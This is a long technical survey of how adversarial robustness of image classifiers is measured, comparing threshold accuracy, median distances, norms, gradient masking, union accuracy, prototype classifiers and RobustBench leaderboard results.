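Without adversarial training, the ordinary CNN scores 0% at a threshold of 0.3 and Binary CNN scores 64%. Binary CNN rounds each pixel to black or white at 0.5, so a change of 0.3 can flip a pixel only if it started between 0.2 and 0.8. A black pixel raised to 0.3 rounds back to black, and a white pixel lowered to 0.7 rounds back to white. Since almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, the attacker can flip only the few grey ones, which still fools the network on about a third of the images.

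*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reported that rounding the inputs of a standard CNN makes it about as robust as the Madry model. Schott and colleagues' results confirm this when robustness is measured by the median distance, which is 0.34 for both models, but the models' accuracies at a threshold of 0.3 differ by 24 points.

Rounding helps much less against other norms, and under L2 it does harm. To turn a black pixel white for a model that rounds, the attacker only has to raise it to just over 0.5, because the model then rounds it up to 1. An L2 limit of 1.5 allows about nine such changes of 0.5, but only two full changes from black to white. This probably explains why Binary ABS scores 39% under L2 while ABS scores 80%.

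### The norm changes the verdict

The Madry model scores 88% under L∞, 35% under L2 and 0% under L0. An attacker needs to alter four pixels to fool it on half of the images, compared with nine for the undefended CNN. The Madry model's training images never had a black pixel turned white, because no pixel could change by more than 0.3.

ABS has the opposite weakness, with 80% under L2, 78% under L0 and 8% under L∞. This may be because the formula for its scores uses the L2 distance between the input and images that the model generates. An L2 change of 1.5 can move the input at most 1.5 closer to or further from any generated image. An L∞ change of 0.3 can have an L2 size of up to 8.4 on MNIST, so it can change these distances much more.

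Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some tasks no classifier can do well under two norms at once. In their example, the class y is either +1 or −1. Each sample has one strong feature, which usually equals y, and many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yη, where η is very small. An L1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature, and an L∞ change of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature to that of the other class.

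Shifting the weak features of a sample from class +1 gives exactly the same distribution as flipping the strong feature of a sample from class −1, but the correct labels differ. A classifier that gets one kind right must get the other wrong, so its error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

This task is artificial, and the proof does not show that MNIST has the same conflict. In practice, though, when Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together, the networks kept only about 50% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among the three norms. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this failure to gradient masking, which also distorted earlier measurements of the Madry model.

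### The attack changes the verdict

The Madry model's score of 35% under L2 comes from combining many attacks. Most of those attacks, used alone, would have made the model look very robust:

| L2 attack on the Madry model | Median distance | Score at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | ∞ | 96% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.4 | 96% |
| Transfer attacks | 3.7 | 94% |
| Basic iterative method | 4.8 | 88% |
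| Boundary Attack | 1.4 | 37% |
| All attacks together | 1.4 | 35% |

The fast gradient method is the L2 counterpart of the one-step attack from the panda example. Against this model, it does no better than random noise. The basic iterative method, another name for projected gradient descent, does only a little better. The Boundary Attack uses no gradients. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified.

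When attacks that don't use gradients succeed far more often than attacks that do, the likely cause is gradient masking. Adversarial examples lie close by, but the gradients give an attacker no useful direction for finding them. The evaluator then records a distance that is much too large.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the same first-layer filters that protect the network under L∞. For a black pixel, the filter's output is 0 and stays at 0 until the pixel passes 0.3. The gradient at the starting point is therefore also 0, which implies that changing the pixel would have no effect. That is correct under an L∞ limit of 0.3 but wrong under an L2 limit of 1.5, which allows nine pixels to rise by 0.5 each, well past the point where the filters respond. Plotted against the size of the change, the network's error is flat at first and then jumps, so a gradient attack that starts on the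 flat part has no slope to follow.

Nobody designed the Madry model to mask its gradients. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on all three norms also learned to mask their gradients, even though their training included gradient attacks under L1 and L2. Masking made those attacks fail, which lowered the training error just as real robustness would have. But training on L1 or L2 attacks alone seemed to make networks genuinely robust to them.

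The L0 results show, without any L2 attack, that some of the L2 distances reported for the Madry model are too large. On half of the images, changing at most four pixels fools the model. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the L2 size of these changes is at most √4 = 2. The true median L2 distance therefore cannot exceed 2, but the basic iterative method gave 4.8. According to Schott and colleagues, the original evaluation of the Madry model had reported more than 5.

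The Boundary Attack isn't always the strongest either. Used alone, it leaves Binary CNN with an L2 score of 84%, while the basic iterative method leaves it with 11%. Rounding is a step function with no useful gradient, so the researchers computed gradients as if the rounding were absent. For the two rounding models, they also shrank the change in every adversarial example by moving each altered pixel as close to its original value as possible without changing the rounded image. Binary ABS would have won under L2 with 91% if the Boundary Attack had been the only attack, but all the attacks together reduce its score to 39%.

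### The case for the median and the case against it

Schott and colleagues prefer the median because it needs no threshold, is hardly affected by a few extreme distances, and summarises most of the measured distributions well. They also report threshold accuracy because other papers commonly do. Their L∞ results support their preference for the median, since the scores at 0.3 alone don't show how little the Madry model's robustness extends beyond that threshold.

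But the median is also only one point on the robustness curve, which plots threshold accuracy at every threshold, and it doesn't show how many samples fail at smaller changes. Binary CNN and the Madry model both have an L∞ median of 0.34, but changes of at most 0.3 can fool Binary CNN on 36% of samples and the Madry model on only 12%.

Under L0, Binary ABS has a much larger median than ABS, 36 pixels against 22, but their scores at 12 pixels are close, 82% and 78%, so the two models have nearly the same share of fragile samples. Under L2, the median and the score also rank two models differently, though the differences are small. The Madry model has a slightly larger median than Binary ABS (1.4 against 1.3) but a lower score at 1.5 (35% against 39%).

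If there is a good reason to expect an attacker with a particular limit, threshold accuracy at that limit is more relevant, and a median can mislead. There was no such reason for the L∞ limit of 0.3 in this comparison. The Madry model had been trained with that limit, which gave it an advantage over the others. Without a reason to prefer one limit, the median is a fairer summary, but it should still be reported with the lower part of the distribution. Schott and colleagues plotted the full distribution for every model and norm, and they cite these plots as evidence that the Madry model's lead depends on the threshold.

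Brendel and colleagues, who include three of the four researchers behind the 2018 comparison, later used both measures, reporting medians for L0, L1 and L2, and accuracy at a fixed limit for L∞. They set a separate L∞ limit for each model, aiming for roughly 50% accuracy. These limits work well for comparing attacks on one model, because differences are hard to see when every score is close to zero or to clean accuracy. They do not help to rank models, because the limit differs from model to model.

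### What became of the figures

Later attacks lowered the Madry model's L2 results further. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions. Their attack looks for the smallest successful change within one region, then picks a random point near the best adversarial example so far and repeats the search in that point's region. It checks up to 500 regions from each of five starting points. Because it doesn't follow the gradient of the network's error, it can keep searching where that error is flat.

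They tested an adversarially trained network that Madry's group had released for a public challenge, using the first 500 MNIST test images. The accuracies at two L2 limits were as follows:

| Attack | L2 limit 1.5 | L2 limit 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Projected gradient descent, 10,000 restarts | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| Region-by-region attack | 25.8% | 3.2% |

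Even 10,000 restarts did not overcome the masking. The 25.8% is well below the 35% that Schott and colleagues had measured with all their attacks, though they may have used different images. An undefended network from the same challenge was still 7.8% accurate at a threshold of 1.5 and 0.2% accurate at 2.0, so the adversarially trained network is still somewhat more robust under L2. Its advantage in median distance is very small. Brendel and colleagues later reduced the Madry model's L2 median to 1.15, and the undefended CNN in the 2018 comparison had a median of 1.1.

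The ABS figures have had much less outside testing. ABS is harder to attack because its answer comes from an internal search, which prevents an attacker from obtaining exact gradients by the usual automatic method. Schott and colleagues instead used score-based attacks and an attack designed for this model alone. This second attack finds the wrong digit with the highest score, moves the image towards the model's picture of that digit in steps of 1%, and uses binary search to shrink the change after a success. They acknowledged that the lack of gradients might still give ABS an unfair advantage and promised to release the model so that others could attack it. Apart from a lower bound that they derived for its distances, the reliability of the model's scores depends on these attacks.

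Some later papers repeated the scores without running new attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) lists ABS and Binary ABS beside its own networks at limits of 0.3 for L∞, 2.0 for L2 and 10 for L1. The L2 entries, 80% and 39%, are the scores that Schott and colleagues measured at 1.5. They are still upper bounds on the scores at 2.0, because raising the threshold cannot raise a score. In the 2018 measurements, ABS must score at least 50% at 2.0, because its median is 2.3. Binary ABS could score anywhere from 0% to 39%.

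The L1 entries, 78% and 82%, are the 2018 scores for L0 at 12 pixels. The paper notes that the earlier attacks used L0, but these scores cannot be used as L1 results, because an L1 limit of 10 allows small changes to hundreds of pixels, while an L0 limit of 12 allows changes to only 12. For all attacks combined, the paper reports upper bounds of 8% for ABS and 39% for Binary ABS, and a score of 58.4% for its own best network.

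A survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), likewise relies on the original results. It describes ABS as fairly robust under L0 and L2 but very weak under L∞, and notes that Binary ABS works only on greyscale images. It also says the method probably would not scale to many classes, since every class needs its own autoencoder and a separate search for each image. Schott and colleagues had acknowledged this limit for the simple version of their design.

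Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested both ABS models for a different kind of mistake. They altered images to make people see a different digit, and checked whether the models' predictions changed too. For each test image, they found the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and then made the test image more like it. They made 100 altered images under L0 and 100 under L∞, and asked 40 people to label them. People saw a new digit in 55 of the L0 images and 21 of the L∞ images.

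On those 55 L0 images, ABS agreed with the human label 58% of the time, Binary ABS 47% and an undefended network 54%. Each ABS model differs from the undefended network by only two to four images, too few to establish that either is better or worse. The L0 changes also had a median size of 25 pixels, about twice the limit in the 2018 comparison.

The L∞ changes were exactly 0.3 in size, which is within the limit. On the 21 images where people saw a new digit, both ABS models and the undefended network gave the old label every time. Threshold accuracy counts the old label as correct for every change within the limit, so detecting that the digit has changed does not raise a model's score.

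## Prototype classifiers, 2019: threshold accuracy for each attack and each norm

Saralajew and colleagues applied the three thresholds from the 2018 comparison to learning vector quantization (LVQ), a family of classifiers that began with Teuvo Kohonen's work in the 1980s. They used all 10,000 MNIST test images and reported threshold accuracy for each of nine attacks and for the worst case under each norm.

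An LVQ classifier stores labeled prototypes, which are points in the same space as the images, and gives each image the label of the closest prototype. The study's three variants measure distance differently. Generalized LVQ (GLVQ) uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Generalized Matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) first multiplies the image and the prototype by a learned matrix Ω, so it can give some combinations of pixels more weight and ignore others. Generalized Tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) replaces each prototype with a flat 12-dimensional surface and measures the distance to the closest point on it, so a single prototype can cover many variations of a digit.

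Training moves the prototypes to lower the sum, over all training images, of

$$\mu(x) = \frac{d^+(x) - d^-(x)}{d^+(x) + d^-(x)} ,$$

where d⁺ is the squared distance to the closest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ is the squared distance to the closest prototype of any other class. The value lies between −1 and 1, and it is negative when the classifier is right.

### Worst-case scores

The researchers trained each variant twice, once with one prototype per class and once with enough prototypes to bring the model to about a million parameters. For comparison, they included an undefended CNN and the Madry model.

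| Model | Prototypes per class | Clean accuracy | L2 score at 1.5 | L∞ score at 0.3 | L0 score at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | – | 99% | 50% | 0% | 73% |
| Madry | – | 99% | 52% | 93% | 1% |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83% | 49% | 2% | 64% |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95% | 68% | 5% | 79% |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93% | 3% | 0% | 18% |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95% | 68% | 3% | 80% |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97% | 77% | 4% | 85% |

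With one prototype per class, GMLVQ is more accurate than GLVQ on unaltered images (88% against 83%), but its threshold accuracy under L2 is 3%, compared with 49% for GLVQ. GTLVQ with ten prototypes has the highest threshold accuracy under L2 and L0. No prototype model scores above 5% under L∞.

Threshold accuracy depends partly on clean accuracy. GLVQ with one prototype and the CNN have almost the same threshold accuracy under L2, but the attacks lowered the CNN's accuracy by 49 points and GLVQ's by only 34. GLVQ's other errors are images it misclassified before any attack.

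The scores are probably too high, because the researchers ran every attack with Foolbox's default settings. They measured 52% for the Madry model under L2, while Schott and colleagues had measured 35% at the same threshold with a larger set of attacks. GTLVQ's 77% is therefore hard to compare with the 80% that ABS scored in 2018.

The L0 scores are especially doubtful. For all eight models, the worst-case score equals the Pointwise Attack score, so the only other L0 attack, salt-and-pepper noise, made no difference. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compared the Pointwise Attack with its own L0 version of projected gradient descent on MNIST networks, with a limit of 15 pixels. An undefended network kept 25.6% accuracy under the Pointwise Attack and 3.6% under projected gradient descent. A network trained against L2 attacks kept 73.0% and 34.0%. A similar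 gap for GTLVQ would remove much of its L0 score.

### The reversed inequality

Saralajew and colleagues printed their definition with the inequality reversed, so taken literally it counts the attack's successes. But their next sentence describes the score as the model's "remaining accuracy" when only adversarial examples under the threshold are counted, and they say that higher scores mean more robustness.

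The worst-case scores confirm that they mean the remaining accuracy. Taking the smallest distance over several attacks can only increase the number of images at or below the threshold. Under the literal reading, the worst-case score would be at least as high as the score for any single attack. The L2 results for GMLVQ with one prototype show the opposite:

| L2 attack on GMLVQ, one prototype | Median distance | Score at 1.5 |
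|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.6 | 6% |
| Fast gradient method | 0.6 | 7% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.6 | 7% |
| DeepFool | 0.5 | 26% |
| Pointwise Attack | 1.6 | 54% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.3 | 88% |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 3% |

Used alone, the basic iterative method fails to fool the classifier within the limit on about 600 of the 10,000 images, and the other attacks succeed on roughly half of those. DeepFool would look like the strongest attack here if judged only by median distance, because its median is the smallest, but it fails on 26% of the images.

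Applying the printed formula to all test images gives 97% for GMLVQ and 23% for GTLVQ with ten prototypes. Anyone who still took higher scores to be better would rank the least robust model first.

### Why the margin has to be large in input space

All three variants try to keep each image much closer to a prototype of its own class than to any prototype of another class. The hypothesis margin measures how well they succeed. It is half the difference between the image's distance to the closest wrong prototype and its distance to the closest correct one.

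For GLVQ, no change smaller than this margin can alter the answer, because a change of L2 size s brings the image at most s closer to a wrong prototype and takes it at most s further from the correct one. (The same reasoning can yield proofs of robustness, and *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) gives methods for computing exact distances.) Saralajew and colleagues argue that GLVQ is robust because its training enlarges the margin in the space of images, where the attacker makes changes. GMLVQ enlarges the margin after multiplying by Ω, which does not guarantee a large margin in the space of images.

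An example with two-pixel images shows how the two can differ. Suppose the prototypes of classes A and B are at (0, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the image (0.3, 0) belongs to class A. GLVQ uses both pixels. The squared distances from the image to the prototypes are 0.09 and 0.50, so μ is about −0.69, and an attacker needs an L2 change of about 0.20 to reach the boundary.

Suppose GMLVQ learns a matrix that drops the first pixel and keeps the second. The image then coincides with A's prototype, and μ reaches its best possible value of −1. But the prototypes now differ by only 0.1, so raising the second pixel by 0.05 reaches the boundary. The training measure has improved, but the adversarial distance has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

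Saralajew and colleagues suspect that GMLVQ does something similar on MNIST. Without a restriction on Ω, it tends to collapse many dimensions of the data, which helps it classify new images but leaves directions in which a small change has a large effect. GTLVQ also ignores some directions, but only 12 for each prototype, and it measures the other 772 at full length, which may be why it remains robust. The researchers did not test this explanation by preventing the collapse in GMLVQ, because the known penalty for collapse requires a calculation that is too numerically unstable on MNIST.

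The explanation also fits the low L∞ scores. Like ABS, the prototype classifiers are protected against changes that are small in L2, but an L∞ limit of 0.3 allows changes that are much larger in L2.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, studied the same problem in neural networks whose last step is GLVQ. In these networks, the margin is in the output space. If the network never increases the distance between two images by more than a factor of L, a margin of ε guarantees that no input change smaller than ε/L alters the answer. Without a bound on L, the margin doesn't guarantee any robustness to input changes. Shrinking all the outputs to reduce L doesn't help, because it reduces ε by the same factor.

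The researchers added a penalty during training for each image whose distance to a noisy copy grew by more than a chosen factor. On MNIST, accuracy under projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 0.20 was 53% with the penalty and almost zero without it. The penalty also raised the mean L2 distance under the Carlini and Wagner attack from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the mean distance was 0.194 with or without the penalty. But the CIFAR-10 networks still exceeded the chosen factor on 95% of the sampled pairs, compared with 25% on MNIST, so this result provides little evidence about whether a real bound would help.

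### Counting only changes below all three thresholds

An attack that minimises the change in one norm may produce a very large change in another. Saralajew and colleagues therefore suggest a combined score that would count an adversarial example only if its change is below all three thresholds. They think this might be more meaningful than separate scores.

A combined score of this kind can never be lower than the score for any single norm. Every change that is within all three limits is also within the L2 limit, so an image that withstands all changes within the L2 limit also withstands the smaller set. The same holds for L0 and L∞. The opposite approach is to count an image as correct only if it withstands every change that is within at least one of the limits. Researchers call this union accuracy, and it can never be higher than the score for any single norm. Therefore

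$$A_{\text{union}} \;\le\; \min_p A_p \;\le\; \max_p A_p \;\le\; A_{\text{all limits}} .$$

Taken at face value, the measured scores imply that GTLVQ with ten prototypes would score at most 4% if changes had to meet only one of the three limits (the union), and at least 85% if they had to meet all three. The Madry model would score at most 1% for the union and at least 93% for all three. None of the eight models could score above 5% for the union, while a program that always answers "7" would score about 10%.

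With the study's thresholds, the L2 limit of 1.5 is redundant. Changing 12 pixels by 0.3 each, the most the other two limits allow, gives an L2 size of only 0.3 × √12 ≈ 1.04. The combined score would therefore allow exactly the changes that alter at most 12 pixels by at most 0.3 each.

Croce and Hein combined such limits because each has a drawback on its own. An L0 limit lets a few pixels change colour completely, which is easy to see. An L∞ limit keeps each change small, but attacks within it usually alter every pixel, which they consider unrealistic. Earlier researchers had limited the number of changed pixels and set the same cap on how far each could change, but some changes in plain areas such as sky were still visible. Croce and Hein instead gave each pixel its own cap, based on how much the image varies around it. A pixel that matches both neighbours in its row, or both in its column,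 cannot change at all.

These caps raised the scores greatly. On MNIST, an undefended network had 3.6% accuracy when the attacker could change 15 pixels freely, and 49.2% when the attacker could change 50 pixels within their caps. For an adversarially trained network from Madry's group, accuracy rose from 0% to 88.2%, so the capped score barely reflects that network's weakness to a few large changes.

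A cap has much less effect when the other limit is on L1, as Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat found in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026). They kept the L1 limit fixed and capped how far any single colour value could move. In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, each attack kept at least 95% of its success rate under a cap of 32/255 (about 0.13) or tighter. For example, one attack on an ImageNet network succeeded on 89.0% of the correctly classified images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. An L1 limit lets the attacker spread the same total change over many more values, which an L0 limit of 12 pixels prevents.

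The results for adversarially trained networks varied more. On two networks trained against L∞ attacks, the same attack kept 95% of its success rate only without a cap, while another attack kept 95% of its success rate under caps of 64/255 and 4/255.

The experiments also show that an evaluator cannot get the combined score by filtering the results of ordinary attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, Shirian and colleagues compared clipping finished adversarial examples to the cap with searching under the cap from the start. One attack succeeded 46.7% of the time with clipping and 92.2% with the direct search, and another succeeded 3.8% and 91.9% of the time. Discarding the examples that exceed the cap would do no better than clipping, since clipping doesn't change examples already within the cap. Filtering the results of the nine attacks in the 2019 study this way could make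 every model look far more robust than it is.

Measured success rates sometimes rose under a tighter cap, even though a tighter cap can't make the best possible attack stronger. On one ImageNet model, an attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Any adversarial example within the cap is also valid without it, so the uncapped search had missed many adversarial examples.

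A combined limit makes sense if each threshold describes a way a person might notice the change, because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed must stay within all of them. If each threshold instead describes a different attacker, the combined score leaves out most of the changes those attackers can make. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proved that when an L2 limit and an L∞ limit allow regions of equal volume, the fraction of that volume the regions share approaches zero as the number of pixels grows.

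### Requiring robustness to every norm

Union accuracy measures accuracy against an attacker who can choose the norm for each image. To raise it, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several norms at once, using either the average error over the attacks on each training image or only the attack that caused the largest error. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* starts from the second objective, and notes that simple versions of this training multiply the computation by the number of norms.

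Tramèr and Boneh tested their MNIST networks on 1,000 images:

| Trained against | L∞ score at 0.3 | L1 score at 10 | L2 score at 2 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 38.2% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 46.7% | 0.4% |
| All three, average error | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 63.0% | 49.9% |
| All three, largest error | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 63.4% | 52.4% |

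The average of the three scores does not show when a network fails completely. The network trained against L1 attacks averages 43.0%, but an attacker who can choose the norm can fool it on every image.

In the last row, the union is only 3.6 points below the lowest single score. If failures under the three norms were independent, the union would be about 25%, so mostly the same images must fail under all three. The researchers suggest that some images are simply easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack. Still, separate networks reached at least 71.8% against the norm they were trained on, but no single network came within 19 points of that for the union.

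An attacker can also mix norms within one change, for instance by using half of the L∞ limit and half of the L1 limit. Mixing doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the mixture achieves at most a weighted average of what the two attacks achieve alone. But on a CIFAR-10 network trained against both norms, it reduced accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Accuracy against an attacker who combines norms can therefore be lower than union accuracy.

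More recent models still lose much of their score when the attacker can choose the norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, and found that the worst-case score over several norms averaged 23.5 points below the L∞ score. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, built a network that sends each image through components specialised for different norms. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, was 2.37 points higher than the best earlier method they tested.

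Union accuracy also depends on the threshold chosen for each norm, and the most demanding threshold can largely determine the result. For CIFAR-10, *S2O* (2026) reports union accuracy at two sets of thresholds. The first is 2/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, and the second is 8/255 for L∞, 1.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. In the 2019 study, the L∞ threshold of 0.3 alone would keep every prototype model's union accuracy at 5% or less, however well the model did under L2 and L0.

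## Photographs, 2020 to 2026: rankings that change with the threshold

In the 2018 comparison of digit classifiers, moving the L∞ threshold from 0.3 to 0.35 reversed the order of two models. Researchers who work with photographs have found many more such reversals, and some now compare classifiers by the whole robustness curve, which plots threshold accuracy, A_p(t), for every threshold t. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and, with N test samples, drops by 1/N at each sample's adversarial distance.

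Threshold accuracy at a chosen limit is the height of the curve at that limit. For the ten samples in the earlier worked example, the worst-case curve starts at 90%, falls to 80% at t = 0.4, is 40% at t = 1.5 and reaches zero at t = 4.0.

When the curves of two classifiers cross, which one ranks higher depends on the threshold chosen. Otherwise, their order is the same at every threshold, apart from ties.

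### Five networks at three thresholds

Risse and colleagues argued in 2020 that robustness curves should replace single thresholds as the standard way to compare classifiers. They plot the share of samples that an attacker can get wrong, so their curves rise where threshold accuracy falls:

$$R(t) = P\big(\text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le t \text{ has } C(x') \neq y\big) = 1 - A_p(t) ,$$

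with A written as a fraction. They also counted how researchers chose thresholds in 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020. Twelve papers gave results for only one threshold, five for a few, and five for a wide range. Three of the last five were about randomized smoothing, a defence that yields a guaranteed distance for each sample, which makes a curve easy to draw. Another was mainly theoretical. Only one paper measured complete curves with attacks.

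The researchers then tested five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all with the same architecture but different training. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and a third was trained to minimise a "robust loss", a provable upper bound on its error under attack. The last two used a margin penalty, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. One combined it with adversarial training, and the other applied it to L∞ and L1 at once. The table converts the published error rates to threshold accuracy under L∞.

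| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty and adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for L∞ and L1 | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Papers commonly tested CIFAR-10 at thresholds up to about 10/255, so any of these three would have been a normal choice. The networks rank in a different order at each threshold. Adversarial training is best at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, where only the undefended network does worse.

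Some of these changes are more secure than others. Risse and colleagues used projected gradient descent with a software library's default settings, so all of these scores are upper bounds. At 8/255, adversarial training is only one point behind the margin penalty for two norms, and a better attack could easily swap them. The other reversal is much larger, with adversarial training going from 5 points ahead of the robust loss to 19 points behind. To close that gap, a better attack would have to lower the robust-loss network's score by at least 19 points more than it lowers the score for adversarial training, which is already only 8%.

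The researchers also used the curves to look for training that fits one threshold too closely. They examined networks that other researchers had trained with the margin penalty and adversarial training on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, with an L∞ limit of 0.1. Both curves changed slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond the limit, which improves the score at 0.1 without doing much for slightly larger changes. The score at 0.1 alone would not reveal this.

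### Reversals at any thresholds

Risse and colleagues also proved that testing at several thresholds doesn't solve the problem in general. For any two finite sets of positive thresholds that don't overlap, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every threshold in the first set and the other is more robust at every threshold in the second.

The proof places all the data on a line, with class 0 on the left, class 1 on the right, and a wide empty gap between them. Two classifiers each split the line at a single point in the gap and label every sample correctly. Classifier A puts its boundary at the gap's left edge and classifier B at the right edge, so small changes can fool A only on class 0 samples and B only on class 1 samples. The positions of the class 0 samples therefore determine A's curve and those of the class 1 samples determine B's,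 and the proof can choose the two sets of positions independently.

For example, suppose A should win at thresholds 1 and 3, and B at 2 and 4. Put A's boundary at −4 and B's at 4, and use ten samples. Two class 0 samples lie 1.5 to the left of A's boundary and two lie 3.5 to the left. One class 1 sample lies 0.5 to the right of B's boundary, two lie 2.5 to the right, and three lie far away. The scores are:

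| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Classifier B | 100% | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

Placing more samples further out, alternately on the left and the right, would extend the pattern to any length. But the theorem concerns data built for the purpose, so it doesn't show how often the curves of trained networks cross.

Whether two curves cross also depends on the norm, even for linear classifiers. The distance from an input x to a linear classifier's decision boundary is |f(x)| divided by the L1 norm of the weights if measured in L∞, or by their L2 norm if measured in L2. For a classifier with weights (3, 4), these norms are 7 and 5, so every L∞ distance is 5/7 of the L2 distance. For weights (5, 0), the two distances are equal. Switching from L2 to L∞ therefore shifts the first classifier's curve towards zero but doesn't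 change the second's, so curves that cross in L2 may not cross in L∞.

Trained networks showed a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Risse and colleagues compared two networks. The first was trained with the margin penalty and adversarial training under L2, and the second was the network whose penalty covered L∞ and L1. The first was more robust at an L∞ threshold of 2/255, and the second was more robust at an L2 threshold of 0.1, both typical thresholds in the literature.

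### One threshold for everyone

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), instead fixed one threshold for each norm and dataset. Their public leaderboard uses 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. They took these limits from earlier papers, where the limits were meant to be too small to change an image's true class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, say 8/255 is still the most common setting for CIFAR.

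The founders of RobustBench were less worried about thresholds than about weak attacks. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which merely defeated the attacks their inventors had tried. RobustBench therefore runs AutoAttack on every model. Its four attacks are:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual training error.
- Auto-PGD with a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a network multiplies all its logits by a constant.
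- A version of FAB that aims at particular wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs but no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. This saves time and doesn't change the leaderboard score, which depends only on whether any attack succeeds on each image at one threshold.

RobustBench also excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation for each input. These features often make attacks fail without making the model much more robust. RobustBench's rules would exclude at least three of the six digit classifiers from 2018: ABS, which searches for the best explanation of each image, and the two models that round their inputs.

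AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets the restrictions. On one model with an unusual activation function, Square Attack found many adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed, which suggests gradient masking. The model's accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, including with attacks designed for a particular model. According to RobustBench, these attacks are very useful but take a lot of time and by definition cannot be standardized.

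### The leading scores

RobustBench ranks networks by the second column. In April 2026, the leader for CIFAR-10 under L∞ was a large network trained with 300 million synthetic images, with 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. The 2018 network from Madry's group has 44.04% at 8/255. If only AutoAttack counted, MeanSparse would lead with 75.28%.

MeanSparse is added to a network that has already been trained. It flattens small variations in the network's internal values to try to remove the attacker's changes. This also disturbs the gradients that an attack needs. To get around this, evaluators ran the two Auto-PGD attacks with approximate gradients for the flattening step, much as Schott and colleagues had done for rounding. The first two rows below come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard and the third from its CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

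| Original network | Best known accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each row shows a gain of 1 to 2 points under AutoAttack but a loss with the better gradients. Even when a leaderboard fixes the threshold, its results still depend on the attack, and here the choice of attack mattered as much as the improvement being tested.

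*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in two further categories, at 87.28% for CIFAR-10 under L2 and 62.12% for ImageNet under L∞. These two scores may be too high for the same reason. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

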